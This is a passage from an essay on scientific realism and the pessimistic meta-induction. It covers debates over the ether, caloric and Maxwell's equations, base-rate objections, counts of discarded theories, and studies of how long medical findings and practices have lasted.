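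Poincaré also noticed that several theories of how materials spread light into colours started from very different assumptions and ended with the same equations. He concluded that the true part of each theory was the part they shared. Levins reasoned in much the same way about his population models 64 years later. Both arguments need the same caution, because theories can also share a mistake.

### Weinberg and Levine on Maxwell's equations

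The Nobel Prize-winning physicist Steven Weinberg used a similar idea against Kuhn in a 1998 essay in The New York Review of Books. He distinguished a "hard" part of modern physical theories, which lasts, from a "soft" part, which changes. The hard part is mostly the equations and an understanding of how to apply them. The soft part is the picture of reality that physicists use to explain to themselves why the equations work. Weinberg wrote that people need not worry about Maxwell's equations, for example, becoming false.

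Weinberg was speaking of theories in their mature form. Maxwell's own 1873 treatise treated electric and magnetic fields as tensions in the ether. By 1900 physicists had a version of his theory that did not need the ether, and students learn that version.

He also answered Kuhn's argument that words such as "mass" changed their meaning with Einstein. He said that physicists today usually use "mass" to mean a property that does not depend on a body's speed, which is close to what physicists meant before relativity. This deals with only part of the problem, since Newton's and Einstein's theories still disagree about the mass of a whole system.

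Alex Levine, a philosopher at Lehigh University, objected in a letter printed in The New York Review of Books in February 1999 that Maxwell and his followers had not offered their equations as approximations. If a theory is offered as a complete description, Levine argued, anyone who calls it approximately true is admitting that it is false. Navigators still calculate as if the stars were fixed to a sphere turning around the Earth, though hardly any of them believe it.

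Weinberg replied that we can make precisely true statements about an approximate theory. Maxwell's equations give slightly wrong values for electric and magnetic fields, but the error becomes as small as we like if the fields are weak enough and change slowly enough. He added that many earlier physicists had suspected their theories were approximate. For example, Simon Newcomb speculated before general relativity that Newton's inverse-square law might not be exact.

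Weinberg's revised claim looks safe, but it is not the claim that most of Maxwell's followers accepted, and, as with Newton's law, physicists could not state the limits until they had a better theory. Levine's navigators can also make a claim of this form. The Earth's change of position as it orbits the Sun alters the direction of even the nearest star by less than two arcseconds, and of distant stars by much less. So it is precisely true that the error from putting the Earth at the centre of a sphere of stars becomes as small as we like if the stars are far enough away. By this standard the navigators' sphere is also permanent, although nothing like it exists.

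Weinberg would not have been troubled that an equation can be permanent while the picture of nature behind it is false, because he expected this to happen to the physics he had helped to create. The Standard Model, the theory of elementary particles, takes fields to be the basic constituents of nature. It leaves out gravity and has at least eighteen constants that physicists adjust to fit their measurements. Weinberg reported that physicists widely regard it as an approximation to some unknown theory that may not involve fields at all. He was therefore close to the pessimists about whether today's explanations in physics will last. He also said that he did not know enough about the history of biology to judge whether his argument applies there, so it offers little help with the failures in medicine and public health that worried Levins.

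### Is structure enough to know?

Structural realists say that we can know how unobservable things are related without knowing what they are. The mathematician Max Newman had already found a problem with this in 1928, when Bertrand Russell held a version of the view.

William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman concluded in 1985 that someone who believes only in a theory's structure believes nothing beyond its observable predictions, except perhaps something about how many things exist. Suppose all we know about three hidden things is that some relation puts them in order. We can put any three things in order, such as a spoon, the Moon and a lawsuit, by defining a relation that holds only between the spoon and the Moon, the spoon and the lawsuit, and the Moon and the lawsuit. So all we know about the hidden things is that there are at least three of them. We can do the same with any structure,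 as long as there are enough things in the world.

One reply is that structural realists mean only natural relations, such as those between causes and effects, so invented relations should not count. Demopoulos answered that scientists also make important claims about relations that are not natural in this sense. Even so, the reply works well for Fresnel's equations. A physicist who accepts them believes that the incoming wave produces the reflected one and that the size of one determines the size of the other, which is a stronger claim than that some pattern exists. But this is no longer knowledge of pure structure, because it includes what kind of relation connects the two waves.

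There is a more practical reason to doubt that preserved structure means anything. Stemeroff (2022) quotes Psillos's worry that keeping it could be merely "a pragmatic feature of scientific practice". Physicists who have spent years learning to solve an equation have an obvious reason to use it again. This probably explains some of the continuity in mathematical methods, but not the survival of Fresnel's formulas, which follow from the conditions that Maxwell's theory sets at the surface of the glass, whether or not physicists find them convenient.

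### Selective realism and the speed of sound

Philip Kitcher in 1993 and Psillos in 1999 wanted to save more than structure. They defended selective realism, the view that we should trust the parts of a theory that produced its successes, including what those parts imply about unobservable things, and need not trust the rest. Newton, for example, thought the centre of the solar system was at absolute rest. His predictions would have been the same if the whole system were drifting steadily through space, so their success was no evidence for this belief.

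Caloric is a harder case, because people who believed in it made real discoveries. One of them concerned the speed of sound. Sound travels through air as a series of small squeezes, and its speed is the square root of the air's stiffness divided by its density. Newton assumed in effect that squeezing air by 1% raises its pressure by 1%, which is correct if its temperature stays the same. The stiffness is then equal to the pressure. For air at sea level and 15 °C, with the pressure in pascals and the density in kilograms per cubic metre, the speed comes out at

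√(101,325 / 1.225) ≈ 288 metres per second

Sound actually travels at about 340 metres per second in such air. Pierre-Simon Laplace explained the difference in the early nineteenth century. Air warms up when something squeezes it, as it does in a bicycle pump, and a sound wave passes too quickly for the heat to escape. The extra warmth raises the pressure further, so a 1% squeeze raises it by about 1.4%. The corrected speed is

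√(1.4 × 101,325 / 1.225) ≈ 340 metres per second

The number 1.4 is the ratio between the heat needed to warm air that is free to expand and the heat needed to warm the same air in a closed container. Experimenters can measure it without measuring the speed of sound, so Laplace was not simply adjusting the formula to get the right answer.

Laplace thought of heat as caloric. On this view, air contains some caloric in a latent form that a thermometer does not detect, and squeezing the air drives some of this caloric out. Physicists now think that squeezing air does work on it and makes its molecules move faster.

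Psillos argued that Laplace had not needed caloric. The calculation requires only that air warms when squeezed and that the heat has no time to escape, and physicists still believe both. Chang (2003) disagreed in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*, arguing that beliefs about the properties of caloric as a material substance were central to the theory's successes. Here, Laplace used latent caloric to explain why squeezing air warms it.

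Whether caloric was needed depends on what "needed" means. We can derive the right speed of sound without mentioning caloric, so in that sense it wasn't needed. But in that sense almost no hidden cause is needed, because we can always replace it with the weaker claim that something has the right effects. A realist who dropped caloric for this reason would have to drop molecules too, an objection Stanford made to Kitcher's version of selective realism. If we ask instead what Laplace relied on when he reasoned about heat, caloric was needed. A selective realist needs a standard between these two that keeps molecules and excludes caloric. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus among the realists who have looked for one.

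Psillos treated the ether differently. He accepted that Fresnel had needed it, but said that Fresnel's word "ether" referred to what we call the electromagnetic field. This is less arbitrary than it may sound, because scientists' choice of words is partly an accident. Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, argues that keeping a word can hide a radical change of theory. Physicists still speak of atoms, although the original atoms were by definition indivisible and ours are not. Myrvold adds that dropping a word can hide continuity. If physicists had gone on calling the field "the ether", Laudan's list would have been shorter by two, with no change to the physics.

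### Recognizing the survivors in advance

We know which parts of Fresnel's theory lasted because we have Maxwell's, which physicists in 1850 did not have. Stanford's main objection to selective realism is that its defenders have identified the trustworthy parts of old theories only in hindsight. They look for whatever resembles present science and credit it with the old theory's success. Such a resemblance is easy to find, and unless we already assume that present science is right, it is not evidence that scientists were getting things right. It also doesn't help anyone decide which parts of a current theory to believe. For that, Stanford said, we need a rule that people could have applied before the old theory failed.

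Psillos thought scientists at the time could make this judgement. Joseph Black, the Scottish chemist who discovered latent heat, would not commit himself on whether heat is a substance. Lavoisier and Laplace wrote that their way of measuring heat did not depend on the answer. Stanford replied that Black was wary of theories in general, like many Scottish followers of Newton, so his caution tells us little about caloric in particular. Black also called a fluid theory of heat the most probable he knew, and thought latent heat counted against the rival view that heat is motion.

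Some philosophers believe that such disputes can't be settled, because each side interprets the history according to its own philosophy. Cañas (2025), in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, argues that ordinary standards for judging historical evidence are enough to settle this one. By those standards, Stanford seems to have the better case about Black. Scientists have also been confidently wrong about which parts of their theories were secure, as Maxwell was when he ranked the ether above every other theoretical entity.

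Poincaré's own favourite example shows that it isn't enough to trust a theory's equations and not its physical picture, as structural realists appear to recommend. In 1824 Sadi Carnot, a French engineer who also believed in caloric, concluded that the most work an engine can get from a given amount of heat depends only on the temperatures it works between. Physicists still accept this. By the modern formula, an engine that takes 100 joules of heat from a boiler at 500 kelvin and releases heat at 300 kelvin can do at most 40 joules of work. But Carnot also assumed that all the heat leaving the boiler reaches the cold side, just as all the water that turns a mill wheel reaches the bottom. When the engine does 40 joules of work, only 60 joules of heat reach the cold side, because the other 40 have become work.

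Both of Carnot's claims were relations between measurable quantities, and nobody in 1824 could have used that fact to tell which would last. Poincaré described how physicists abandoned all of Carnot's ideas when they learned that heat can turn into work. Rudolf Clausius later went back to them and was able to separate the true relations from the false ones because he had better evidence about heat.

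Poincaré did make predictions, though. In 1902 the best theory of light and electricity was Hendrik Lorentz's, which still included an ether. Poincaré wrote that the theory would probably have to be modified but not destroyed. He also predicted that more exact optical experiments would only ever reveal the motion of material bodies relative to each other. Three years later Einstein dropped the ether but kept Lorentz's main equations, and experiments have gone as Poincaré expected. He did less well when he distrusted claims about what exists. He thought belief in electrons might fall out of favor, but it hasn't. One physicist's forecasts are a weak test, but they show that people can sometimes identify the lasting part of a theory before the theory is replaced.

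### False assumptions that worked

Structural and selective realists both expect to find something true behind a successful prediction. Vickers (2019), in *4 convincing scientific theories that fooled scientists for decades*, gives examples of scientists who predicted correctly while relying on badly mistaken ideas.

In 1811 the anatomist Johann Friedrich Meckel predicted that human embryos would be found to have gill slits. He thought that humans were the most perfect animals and that, as they develop, they pass through the forms of all the less perfect ones, including fish. In 1827 researchers found gill-like slits in the necks of human embryos. Biologists now explain the resemblance by humans' shared ancestry with fish, and they no longer rank animals by perfection. Meckel's reason for his prediction was false. A selective realist could say that he was still right to expect human embryos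 to resemble other animals, but that claim adds very little to the prediction itself.

James Hutton, the eighteenth-century geologist, believed that the Earth constantly renews itself so that people will always have somewhere to live. From this he correctly predicted that geologists would find veins of granite running through other rocks, and places where new layers lie at a sharp angle to the older ones beneath. His useful ideas about how land forms are hard to separate from his belief that the Earth has a purpose, because that belief convinced him that something must replace the land that erosion wears away.

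The examples from physics are more precise. In Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, electrons circled the nucleus like planets, which physicists no longer believe. Bohr first calculated that certain lines in the spectrum of ionized helium should have exactly four times the frequency of the corresponding hydrogen lines. When a critic pointed out that the measured ratio was 4.0016, Bohr allowed for the slight movement of the nucleus and got 4.00163. Vickers says Bohr was lucky that his model, though wrong in fundamental ways, contained just enough truth for the calculation to work.

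Arnold Sommerfeld then made the orbits elliptical and took account of relativity, and in 1916 he obtained an equation for the fine details of the hydrogen spectrum. Paul Dirac derived the same equation in 1928 from relativistic quantum mechanics, in which electrons have no orbits. Physicists have long regarded this as a shocking coincidence. The case fits structural realism well enough, since the equation survived when the orbits were abandoned. Selective realists have more trouble with it, because Sommerfeld used the orbits to derive the equation. A physicist in 1920 who trusted the parts of the theory that had produced its success would have trusted the orbits.

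Vickers does not think these cases should shake our confidence in science. He says that evidence is rarely so misleading, and that radically false theories usually make radically false predictions. He may well be right, but like Laudan he gives examples rather than a count.

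## Whether the historical record supports the pessimistic conclusion

Laudan and Vickers gave examples of successful theories that were false, but neither counted how many successful theories were true. Since 2001 several philosophers have argued that even a long list of examples would prove little unless we knew how the examples compare with the rest of science. A few people have tried to count.

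### Successful theories and base rates

The base rate is the share of true theories among all the theories scientists consider, successful or not. Suppose scientists consider 1,000 theories, of which 100 are true. If all the true theories succeed, and so do 5% of the 900 false ones, most of the successful theories are true. But if only 10 of the 1,000 are true, most of the successful ones are false.

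| | 100 true theories | 10 true theories |
|---|---|---|
| True theories that succeed | 100 | 10 |
| False theories that succeed | 45 | about 50 |
| Share of successful theories that are true | 69% | 17% |

Success is an equally good test of truth in both columns. The results differ only because the second column has fewer true theories to begin with.

Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, used this point against Laudan, who had concluded from his examples that success is not a reliable sign of truth. Lewis replied that the examples may show only that true theories used to be scarce. Laudan guessed that there were six successful false theories for every successful true one. If all true theories succeed and 5% of false ones do, there must have been 120 false theories for every true one, because 5% of 120 is six. A realist can accept this and still trust today's successful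 theories, as long as true theories have become much more common. If half of today's candidates are true and the success rates are the same, about 95% of the successful ones are true.

Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, also turned the same point against the realists. Their example was a medical test that detects every case of a disease but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, about 51 in 1,000 will test positive and only one of them will be ill, so a patient who tests positive has about a 2% chance of having the disease. Many people would guess 95%, and psychologists have found that physicians are prone to the same mistake. Magnus and Callender think realists make it too when they argue that a theory's success would be a miracle if the theory were false. A successful theory may still be more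 likely false than true, even if false theories rarely succeed.

They thought this explained why the dispute had gone on for so long. Pessimists look for more examples of successful theories that were false, while realists tighten the definition of success so that fewer false theories meet it. Neither side can work out how likely a successful theory is to be true without knowing the base rate, and each can assume a rate that suits its position.

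### Why history does not give us the base rate

To find the base rate, we would need a list of all the theories that scientists considered, including the failures, and a way of telling which were true. Textbooks give a biased sample because they largely include theories that succeeded. It also isn't clear what counts as one theory. Magnus and Callender ask how many theories of Newtonian mechanics there were, since it changed over time and differed between physicists. A patient with a hidden disease eventually develops symptoms, but we have no comparable sign that a theory is true, because a true theory only keeps passing tests and a false one can do the same for two centuries.

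Lewis thought we could learn whether history supports realism only from a thorough survey of past theories, "true and false, successful and unsuccessful", and said nobody had attempted one. Even a perfect survey would give us only the base rate for past theories. Magnus and Callender compare this to pouring half the balls from one urn into another and then drawing only from the second. We can learn about the first urn from the second only if the two contain the same mixture, and realists and pessimists disagree about whether they do.

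Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, doubts that anyone could define the group of theories to survey. It might include only proposals by eminent scientists, or everything in the journals. The choice affects Lewis's argument. Suppose we add 900 false theories to the first column of the table, all of which failed immediately. The share of false theories that succeed drops from 5% to 2.5%, so success now looks like a better test of truth. But the successful theories haven't changed, and 69% of them are still true, so it would be odd if the added failures made us more confident in electrons.

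This seems right, and it simplifies the problem. To estimate what proportion of successful theories are true, we could check how many of the successful theories of the past have held up, without counting the unsuccessful ones. Laudan's guess was about that proportion. The base-rate objection is then that the proportion may have changed since.

Saatsi also thinks that Lewis's reply leaves realists with too much to prove. If most successful past theories were false, people who inferred truth from success were usually wrong, even if the reason was that few theories were true. A realist who makes the same inference today has to explain why it should work better now. A good answer would be that true theories are more common now, but that claim needs its own evidence.

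Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, questions the comparison with medical tests because it assumes we have picked a theory at random from a population, which we cannot assume here. A doctor may know nothing about a patient except a test result, whereas physicists know a great deal about general relativity besides its success. Ignoring a known base rate is also different from not having one. Still, Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, sees little hope for a version of the realists' argument that uses only probabilities, and considers whether realists should instead argue that truth is the best explanation of success. Magnus and Callender had already considered that argument and thought it would persuade only people who already trust this kind of inference.

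They advised giving up general arguments about successful theories and judging each theory by the evidence for it. Max Planck, once a forceful opponent of atoms, changed his mind because of arguments and experiments about atoms, and nobody tried to persuade him that theories about atoms usually turn out to be true. Base rates can matter in particular cases too, but scientists can often estimate them in those cases. When physicists looked for the W particle, which is involved in radioactive decay, they had to know how often other events would produce the same signals, and they could work this out from theories they had tested separately.

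This is good advice for physicists, but it is less useful to someone who cannot judge the evidence for atoms and has to decide how far to trust the people who can. That person has good reason to look at experts' record and ask how often they have been wrong when they felt equally sure.

### One field can do most of the discarding

In 2002 the philosopher Marc Lange pointed out a different problem with counting discarded theories, which he called the turnover fallacy. Saatsi explains it with a company whose board has ten seats and has had 240 changes of membership in ten years. Nine of the members may have served all ten years while the tenth seat changed hands about twice a month, so a new member can't conclude from the number of changes that most of the board will be gone within a year.

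The same thing can happen in science. Suppose there are ten fields, each with one accepted theory at a time. Nine fields still have their first theory, while the tenth has discarded 20 and is now on its 21st. In all, scientists have discarded 20 of 30 theories, or two thirds. Yet all ten current theories may be true, and nine of them have never been seriously challenged.

Lange concluded that a pessimist needs a different premise, that at most times in the past, most of the theories scientists then accepted were false. This premise does not hold in the example, where nine of the ten theories accepted at any past time are still accepted. To test the premise, a historian should pick a date, such as 1850, and find out what share of the theories accepted then have since turned out to be false. Counting every theory ever held gives too much weight to fields that replace their theories quickly.

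Laudan's examples come from astronomy, medicine, chemistry, geology and several other fields, so the turnover was not limited to one science. But they do not show whether most fields had a false theory at any one time.

Saatsi replies instead that Laudan is making the counterexample argument, which twenty successful false theories support even if they all come from one field. He also argues that success is the only evidence for the nine stable theories. A realist might answer that their having lasted is further evidence of truth, but Saatsi wrote in 2005 that he knew of nobody who had developed such an argument.

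The example also shows that pessimism can be reasonable in one field and not in others. Scientists in the tenth field should probably expect a 22nd theory. Ruhmkorff, in *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*, defends a pessimistic argument about medical research, but says that such arguments cannot be combined to support pessimism about science in general.

### The growth of science

Fahrbach (2009), in *How the growth of science ends theory change*, argued from how long theories have lasted. Fahrbach measured a theory's lifetime by the amount of scientific work it had survived rather than in years.

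The number of journal articles published each year has doubled every 15 to 20 years for about three centuries. If output doubles every 20 years, the share of all scientific work that scientists did in the last *t* years is

1 − 2^(−*t*/20)

This comes to 50% for the last 20 years, 75% for the last 40 and 94% for the last 80. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price estimated in 1963 that 80 to 90% of scientists who had ever lived were alive, and Fahrbach thinks this was still true in 2009. By comparison, about 7% of people who have ever lived are alive today.

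Scientists gave up all the theories on Laudan's list more than a century ago, when only about 5% of all scientific work up to 2009 had been done. Fahrbach argues that these theories are therefore a poor sample of the history of science. He also points out that physicists changed their theory of light at least four times between 1600 and 1915, while scientists in all fields published about 3 million articles, which is more than one change per million articles. By 2009 scientists were publishing over 6 million articles a year, so at the old rate there should have been a revolution every other month. The New York Times (2026) puts current output at more than 10 million studies and other publications a year, which would mean almost one revolution a month.

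Fahrbach says that scientists' best theories have been almost completely stable since about 1950. His examples include evolution, the periodic table, the conservation of mass-energy, the germ theory of infectious disease, and the claims that the brain is a network of neurons and that the Earth has had many ice ages. He concludes that we should expect such theories to last.

The argument works only if more scientific work means more or better tests of the best theories. Fahrbach admits that he has assumed this and not fully shown it, but he gives some reasons for it. For example, chemists who study a reaction rarely set out to test the periodic table, but the table applies to every reaction, and any reaction could in principle have produced something that does not fit. Millions of experiments have therefore tested the table unintentionally.

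But more papers need not mean better tests. Nineteenth-century astronomers could have published many more papers about slow-moving moons without learning where Newton's law of gravity breaks down. They needed measurements precise enough, or of bodies in strong enough gravity, to reveal its errors. Repeating similar work is much like adding researchers whose instruments all read too high by the same amount. Chemists' work is more varied, so Fahrbach's assumption is more plausible for the periodic table than for a theory that scientists repeatedly apply under the same conditions.

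Fahrbach's list of stable theories is also a problem, because he chose it from theories that scientists accept now, so it could not include one they rejected in 1970. A fairer test would start with the best theories of 1950 and follow them forward. He does challenge pessimists to find theories that were equally successful in the last 50 to 80 years and have since failed, and he says they will struggle to find even one or two. Geology may provide one. Fahrbach himself mentions that plate tectonics had an arguably successful predecessor, which geologists did not give up until the 1960s. He could reply that one exception does little harm to his argument, or that the older geology was never as well supported as the periodic table.

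He also leaves fundamental physics off the list, saying its theories have special problems. This is a large omission because the most impressive discarded theories, such as the ether theory, came from fundamental physics. Several of the claims he does include, such as that sound consists of waves in air and that there are billions of galaxies, are ones few pessimists have wanted to dispute. The list makes a good case that much of science will last, but it provides little evidence that the same is true of physicists' accounts of what the world is ultimately made of.

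### Could every generation have said the same?

Brad Wray objected in 2013 that earlier scientists could have used Fahrbach's argument to defend theories that we now reject. If scientific output doubles every 20 years, the most recent 80 years always contain 94% of all the work done so far. A physicist who assumed that rate in 1900 would have calculated that the wave theory of light, with its ether, had survived 91% of all scientific work, because it had been winning over physicists since about 1830. Newton's theory of gravity would have survived more than 99.9%. By 1920, most leading physicists had given up both the ether and the belief that Newton's law is exact.

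Wray adds in *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science* (2018) that realists who argue like this tacitly claim a privilege for the present. They admit that older theories failed despite succeeding by the standards of their day, but expect newer ones not to fail. Hesse's principle of no privilege ruled out this kind of exception.

In *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, Fahrbach replies that a realist in 1900 could have made a similar argument, but only from much weaker evidence. He says that nearly all refuted theories had been moderately successful at best, while today's best theories have gained an enormous amount of support in the last few decades. He thinks theories stopped failing at a level of success well below that of today's best. If they had kept failing at every level up to the present one, we should expect today's to fail as well.

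The strength of this reply depends on how much more successful today's best theories are than the refuted ones were. Suppose we could score a theory's success from 0 to 100. If the refuted theories had all scored below 20 and today's best scored above 80, the old failures would give us little reason to doubt today's theories. If some refuted theories had scored 75, we would have much more reason. Nobody has such a scale, and Fahrbach acknowledged in the 2009 paper that philosophers still needed a better account of degrees of success. Newton's theory of gravity would surely have scored high in its day, even if physicists have tested some current theories far more severely.

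Fahrbach also considers the complaint that he has set the standard where it suits him. Realists in 2100 may have far better evidence than we do, and may think that only their level of success is enough. He again answers that a large gap separates today's best theories from the refuted ones, which gives him a reason to set the standard where he does.

It is unclear who bears the burden of proof. Wray asks realists to find a relevant difference between past and present theories. Roush, in *Optimism about the Pessimistic Induction*, puts some of the burden on pessimists, who must show that our predecessors' unreliability is relevant to our own. For some theories, the difference is easy to name. Doctors who blamed disease on an imbalance of humours had no way to observe the cause, while doctors today can identify a microbe in a patient's blood, read its genes and kill it with a drug. Nobody has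 identified such a clear difference for theories in fundamental physics, and physicists in 1900 also had precise measurements and successful predictions.

### Random samples from reference books

Laudan chose his examples because they helped his case. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi has tried to avoid this problem by using a random sample. In 2013 he searched for the word "theory" in Oxford's dictionaries of biology, chemistry and physics and in *The Oxford Companion to the History of Modern Science*. He found 124 instances, picked 40 with a random number generator, and sorted them by whether scientists still accept the theory. Scientists had abandoned 15% of the theories in the sample. Abandoned and disputed theories together made up 27%. A sample of 40 laws gave similarly optimistic results.

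In *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, Mizrahi reports a later sample of things that scientists had posited, such as particles and processes. He searched the chemistry and physics dictionaries and the history companion for "theory", "entity" and "posit", found 1,046 entries, and again picked 40 at random.

| Status | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 32 | electrons, isotopes, enzymes, oxidation |
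| Abandoned | 3 | ether, absolute space, epigenesis |
| Debated | 5 | superstrings, multiverse, jumping genes |

Some of this sorting is doubtful. For decades, biologists have accepted that some pieces of DNA, called jumping genes, can move around the genome. Putting jumping genes in the first row would make the result slightly more optimistic.

Wray called the 2013 work preliminary and thought samples of 40 too small to settle the matter. But if 3 of 40 random entries are abandoned, the share abandoned among all 1,046 is very probably below about 20%, so Mizrahi can be fairly sure that scientists still accept most of the entries in these books. A bigger problem than sample size is that the entries may not represent the history of science.

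Frost-Arnold (2015), in *A few thoughts on Moti Mizrahi's "The Pessimistic Induction"*, liked the idea of collecting data but pointed out that three of the four books in the first study are guides to current science. Their editors have little reason to include discarded theories. Suppose scientists have accepted 1,000 theories and discarded 600 of them. If a dictionary covers 90% of the 400 survivors (360) and 10% of the discarded theories (60), a random sample of its entries would suggest that scientists had discarded about 14% of their theories rather than 60%. Mizrahi notes that the chemistry and physics dictionaries do have entries on discarded ideas, including phlogiston and caloric. But these are the famous ones, and an editor could include them while leaving out hundreds of others.

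Frost-Arnold also worried that recent theories in the sample may fail later, because scientists build a new theory to fit the evidence they already have, and contrary evidence may take decades to turn up. Many of the entries may also be too minor to matter to the dispute, which is usually about fundamental theories. This applies even more to the later sample, which includes excitation energy and polar lipids. A chemist could change many beliefs about what holds molecules together and still think that oxidation happens. And a failure rate of 15% or 27% does not seem low enough for realists who say that the success of a false theory would be a miracle, although it would suit a realist who says only that successful theories are more likely true than not.

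Mizrahi also searched the publisher Springer's journal articles for forms of the word "posit" and examined 50 results from the life sciences and 50 from physics, all published since 1982. The life sciences results mentioned 32 things that scientists currently posit, and the physics results mentioned 42. He compared these numbers with the 12 theories on Laudan's list. The comparison proves very little, because Laudan never tried to list every discarded theory, and biologists writing in the 1990s were bound to mention things that biologists believed at the time.

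Mizrahi's search of older journals covers a longer period. "Oxygen" and "molecule" have become more common in scientific articles since the 1800s, while "phlogiston" and "caloric" now appear mostly in articles by historians and philosophers. He dates phlogiston from about 1703 to 1780 and caloric from about 1783 to 1850, whereas chemists have believed in oxygen for well over two centuries. This is good evidence that some theoretical ideas last, but it does not show that most do. A word can also outlast the theory that introduced it, as "atom" did.

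Sampling old books would be a better test. A researcher could take a chemistry or physics encyclopedia from 1850, choose entries at random, and ask specialists which claims scientists still accept. This would avoid the bias towards survivors and meet Lange's demand to look at what scientists accepted at a particular time. Fahrbach could still object that science in 1850 was small and immature, so the researcher should repeat this with books from 1900 and 1950 to see whether the failure rate falls.

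### Failures of whole fields

Levins worried most about beliefs that a whole scientific community shares for social reasons. In *How Common Are Science Failures?*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate how often this happens. He wanted to know how much someone untrained in climate science should trust climate scientists when almost all of them agree.

Alexander counted only failures since 1900 that involved a fundamental theory of a field. Scientists also had to have stubbornly resisted a correct view that was already well known and had many supporters, mostly outside the scientific establishment, and everyone now had to agree that the scientists were wrong. He could think of only three cases: Lysenko's biology in the Soviet Union; Freudian psychoanalysis, which he says dominated psychiatry from about 1930 to 1980; and behaviourism, whose stricter followers in psychology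 denied that thoughts and emotions exist.

He then guessed that there are about 50 fields as important as genetics or psychology, and that each had room for about five major theories in the past century. That makes 250 opportunities for failure, so three failures give a rate of 1.2%. Alexander suspected three more failures that scientists have not yet recognized, which would raise the rate to 2.4%. If he had noticed only half of the unrecognized failures, the rate would be 3.6%.

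Alexander made clear that these numbers are rough. If each field had room for two major theories instead of five, the three known failures would give a rate of 3%. One reader commented that two of the three cases came from a field Alexander knew particularly well, and that the third was exceptionally famous. An agronomist or an economist might have thought of others. If every group of fields had as many failures as psychiatry and psychology, the total would be many times higher, although Alexander argued that psychology is less exact than climatology and should be expected to go wrong more often.

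His conditions also leave out most of the cases the pessimists counted. Alexander explicitly excluded Newton's theory of gravity, because physicists who accepted it were not resisting a better theory they knew about. He measured how often scientists ignore a correct answer, while Laudan asked how often successful theories turn out to be false. The failure rate could therefore be 1 or 2% by Alexander's definition and still be very high by Laudan's.

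The condition that everyone must now agree the view was wrong causes more trouble for Alexander's purpose. It would probably exclude Levins's main example, the forecast that infectious disease would go on declining, because experts kept a milder version of it. It also excludes any mistake that a whole field shares today, because the field's members do not yet agree that they are wrong. Alexander's allowance for unrecognized failures is meant to cover such cases, but it is the part of his estimate with the least evidence.

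## How long published findings have lasted

Published findings are easier to count than theories, because it is hard to agree on what counts as one theory. Each finding has a date and usually a definite conclusion, so researchers can check years later how many have held up. They have done this for medical conclusions and treatments, and more recently for large numbers of studies in social science and biology.

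### Conclusions about liver disease

For *Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues (2002) collected 474 conclusions about adult hepatitis and cirrhosis from articles published between 1945 and 1999. A panel of experts rated each conclusion as still true, still true but obsolete, or false (Clough 2002, *Keeping up with medical 'truth'*).

| Verdict in 2000 | Conclusions | Share |
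|---|---|---|
| Still true | 285 | 60% |
| True but obsolete | 91 | 19% |
| False | 98 | 21% |

An obsolete conclusion is correct but no longer useful, perhaps because doctors now have a better treatment. The experts therefore rejected about one conclusion in five as false.

Poynard and colleagues put the half-life of truth at 45 years. Clough told doctors that by the time they retired, half of what they had learned in medical school would be "false or obsolete". On that reading, the 45-year figure includes obsolete conclusions as well as false ones, and the half-life would be longer if only false conclusions were counted as lost.

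Conclusions from better studies did not last longer, contrary to what Poynard and colleagues had expected. After 20 years, 85% of conclusions from randomized trials still stood, compared with 87% of those from nonrandomized studies. Conclusions from high-quality studies lasted no better than those from low-quality ones. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, had the lowest survival rate, at 57%, plus or minus 10 points, possibly because a new large trial can make a meta-analysis out of date.

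A trial's conclusion mattered much more. Among randomized trials, the estimated 50-year survival was 68% for negative conclusions and 14% for positive ones. A conclusion that a treatment works may be lost because later trials contradict it or because doctors move on to something better. A conclusion that a treatment does nothing is less likely to be lost for the second reason. But hardly anyone was running randomized trials in 1950, so the 50-year figures must rest on very few of them.

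The experts also judged the old conclusions by the medical knowledge of 2000. If they shared a mistake with the original researchers, they would have counted the mistaken conclusion as still true. Levins worried about this kind of error, which a panel of specialists cannot rule out.

### Treatments that failed in trials

Other researchers have studied what doctors do, because a conclusion in a journal may never affect a patient. They call it a medical reversal when a study finds that an established practice is no better than an older or less intensive alternative.

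In *A decade of reversal* (2013), Vinay Prasad and colleagues reviewed all 2,044 original articles that one leading medical journal published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 363 tested a practice that doctors already used. The results reversed the practice in 146 cases (40%), reaffirmed it in 138 (38%) and were inconclusive in the other 79.

Prasad also worked on a larger follow-up, *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019), which covered articles published between 2003 and 2017. The team generally accepted the trial authors' view of whether a result was positive or negative, and asked doctors from various specialties to check the reversals. They also looked for systematic reviews, which gather all the good evidence on a question, and dropped 19 reversals that these reviews contradicted. Reviews confirmed 209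 of the remaining 396 and were inconclusive about 109, and nobody had reviewed the other 78.

One of the reversals concerned stroke patients, who often develop blood clots in their legs. Doctors had used compression on veins since the late nineteenth century, and national guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings after a stroke, although few trials had tested them in these patients. In a trial with about 2,500 patients, clots formed in 10% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who did not. The stockings also caused more harm than going without. Levins expected this kind of surprise when people treat a new case like a familiar one.

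Another trial concerned people trying to lose weight. Those who wore an activity tracker lost 3.5 kg in two years, while those who recorded their activity on a website lost 5.9 kg.

Some of the other reversals are debatable. Herrera-Perez and colleagues include a trial of yearly mammograms for women in their forties. Deaths from breast cancer were 17% lower in the group offered screening, but the margin of error ran from 34% lower to 4% higher, so the trial left open whether screening works at that age.

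A third count covers cancer journals from 2009 to 2018. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis of high-impact oncology journals* lists 64 reversals. For most of them, nobody had yet combined the evidence from several trials.

| Count | Tests of established practices | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A decade of reversal*, one journal | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues, three journals | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
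| Cancer journals | 495 | 64 | 13% |

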